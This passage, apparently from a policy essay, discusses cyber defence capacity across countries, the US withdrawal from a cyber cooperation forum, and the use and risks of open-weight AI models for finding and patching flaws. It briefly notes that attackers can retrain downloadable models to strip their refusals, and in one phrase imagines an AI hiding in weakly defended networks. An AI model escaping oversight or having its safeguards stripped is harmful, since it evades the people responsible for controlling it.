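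A response team also needs somebody to work with when it arrives. Dominioni and Hinkel found that 96% of European states had a national response team in August 2025, compared with 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. The United States used to do much to help other countries build such teams. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates that work among more than 60 countries and many private organisations. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, by a former president of the forum, argues that the withdrawal also hurts Americans, because attackers often route their operations through countries with weak defences. He is defending an organisation he helped to found, but the argument is sound, and it applies equally to an AI looking for somewhere to hide.

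### Models that anyone can download

A country that can't rely on American models can download an open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off. The country also doesn't have to send details of its power stations to a company abroad.

The cost of running a model needn't be an obstacle. Attempts in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 each. At that price, a national response team with $50,000 could make 5,000 attempts without needing a share of the compute of a coalition that holds most of it.

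Open-weight models should be useful for watching networks, checking patches and finding ordinary flaws, but less useful against an attacker who has a newer model. IAPS estimates that Chinese models, which include some of the leading open-weight ones, are about seven months behind American ones. For some work this gap hardly matters. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the June dispute, and the small model in *Certifying Ghosts* matched a leading one at defence. But antirez's OpenBSD example suggests that a weaker model will never find some flaws.

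The main objection to relying on a downloadable model is that attackers can download it too. They can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and no developer can watch what they do and close their accounts, as Anthropic did with the Chinese hackers in 2025. Criminals probably gain more from this than major states, which can build or steal good models anyway. Defenders have some advantages, since they can give the model their private code and full access to their own networks. But they have to act on what it finds, so a bank with a large security team may end up safer, while a hospital with one overworked technician is likely to end up less safe.

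The head start that restricted access gave defenders may be nearly over. If open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by seven months, an equivalent would arrive in November, and in June Anthropic forecast that many competitors would catch up from December onwards. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Unless maintainers patch much faster, attackers will be able to find many of the remaining flaws with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

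The coalition can't choose when that happens, because one developer anywhere can publish a model for the whole world. Countries outside the coalition can't be sure of a steady supply of models, since Chinese officials have discussed restricting access to China's most advanced ones. In the meantime, members could pay maintainers to write patches and help hospitals abroad install them. They could do this even in countries they would never trust with Mythos, because neither the maintainers nor the hospitals need the model to use a finished patch.
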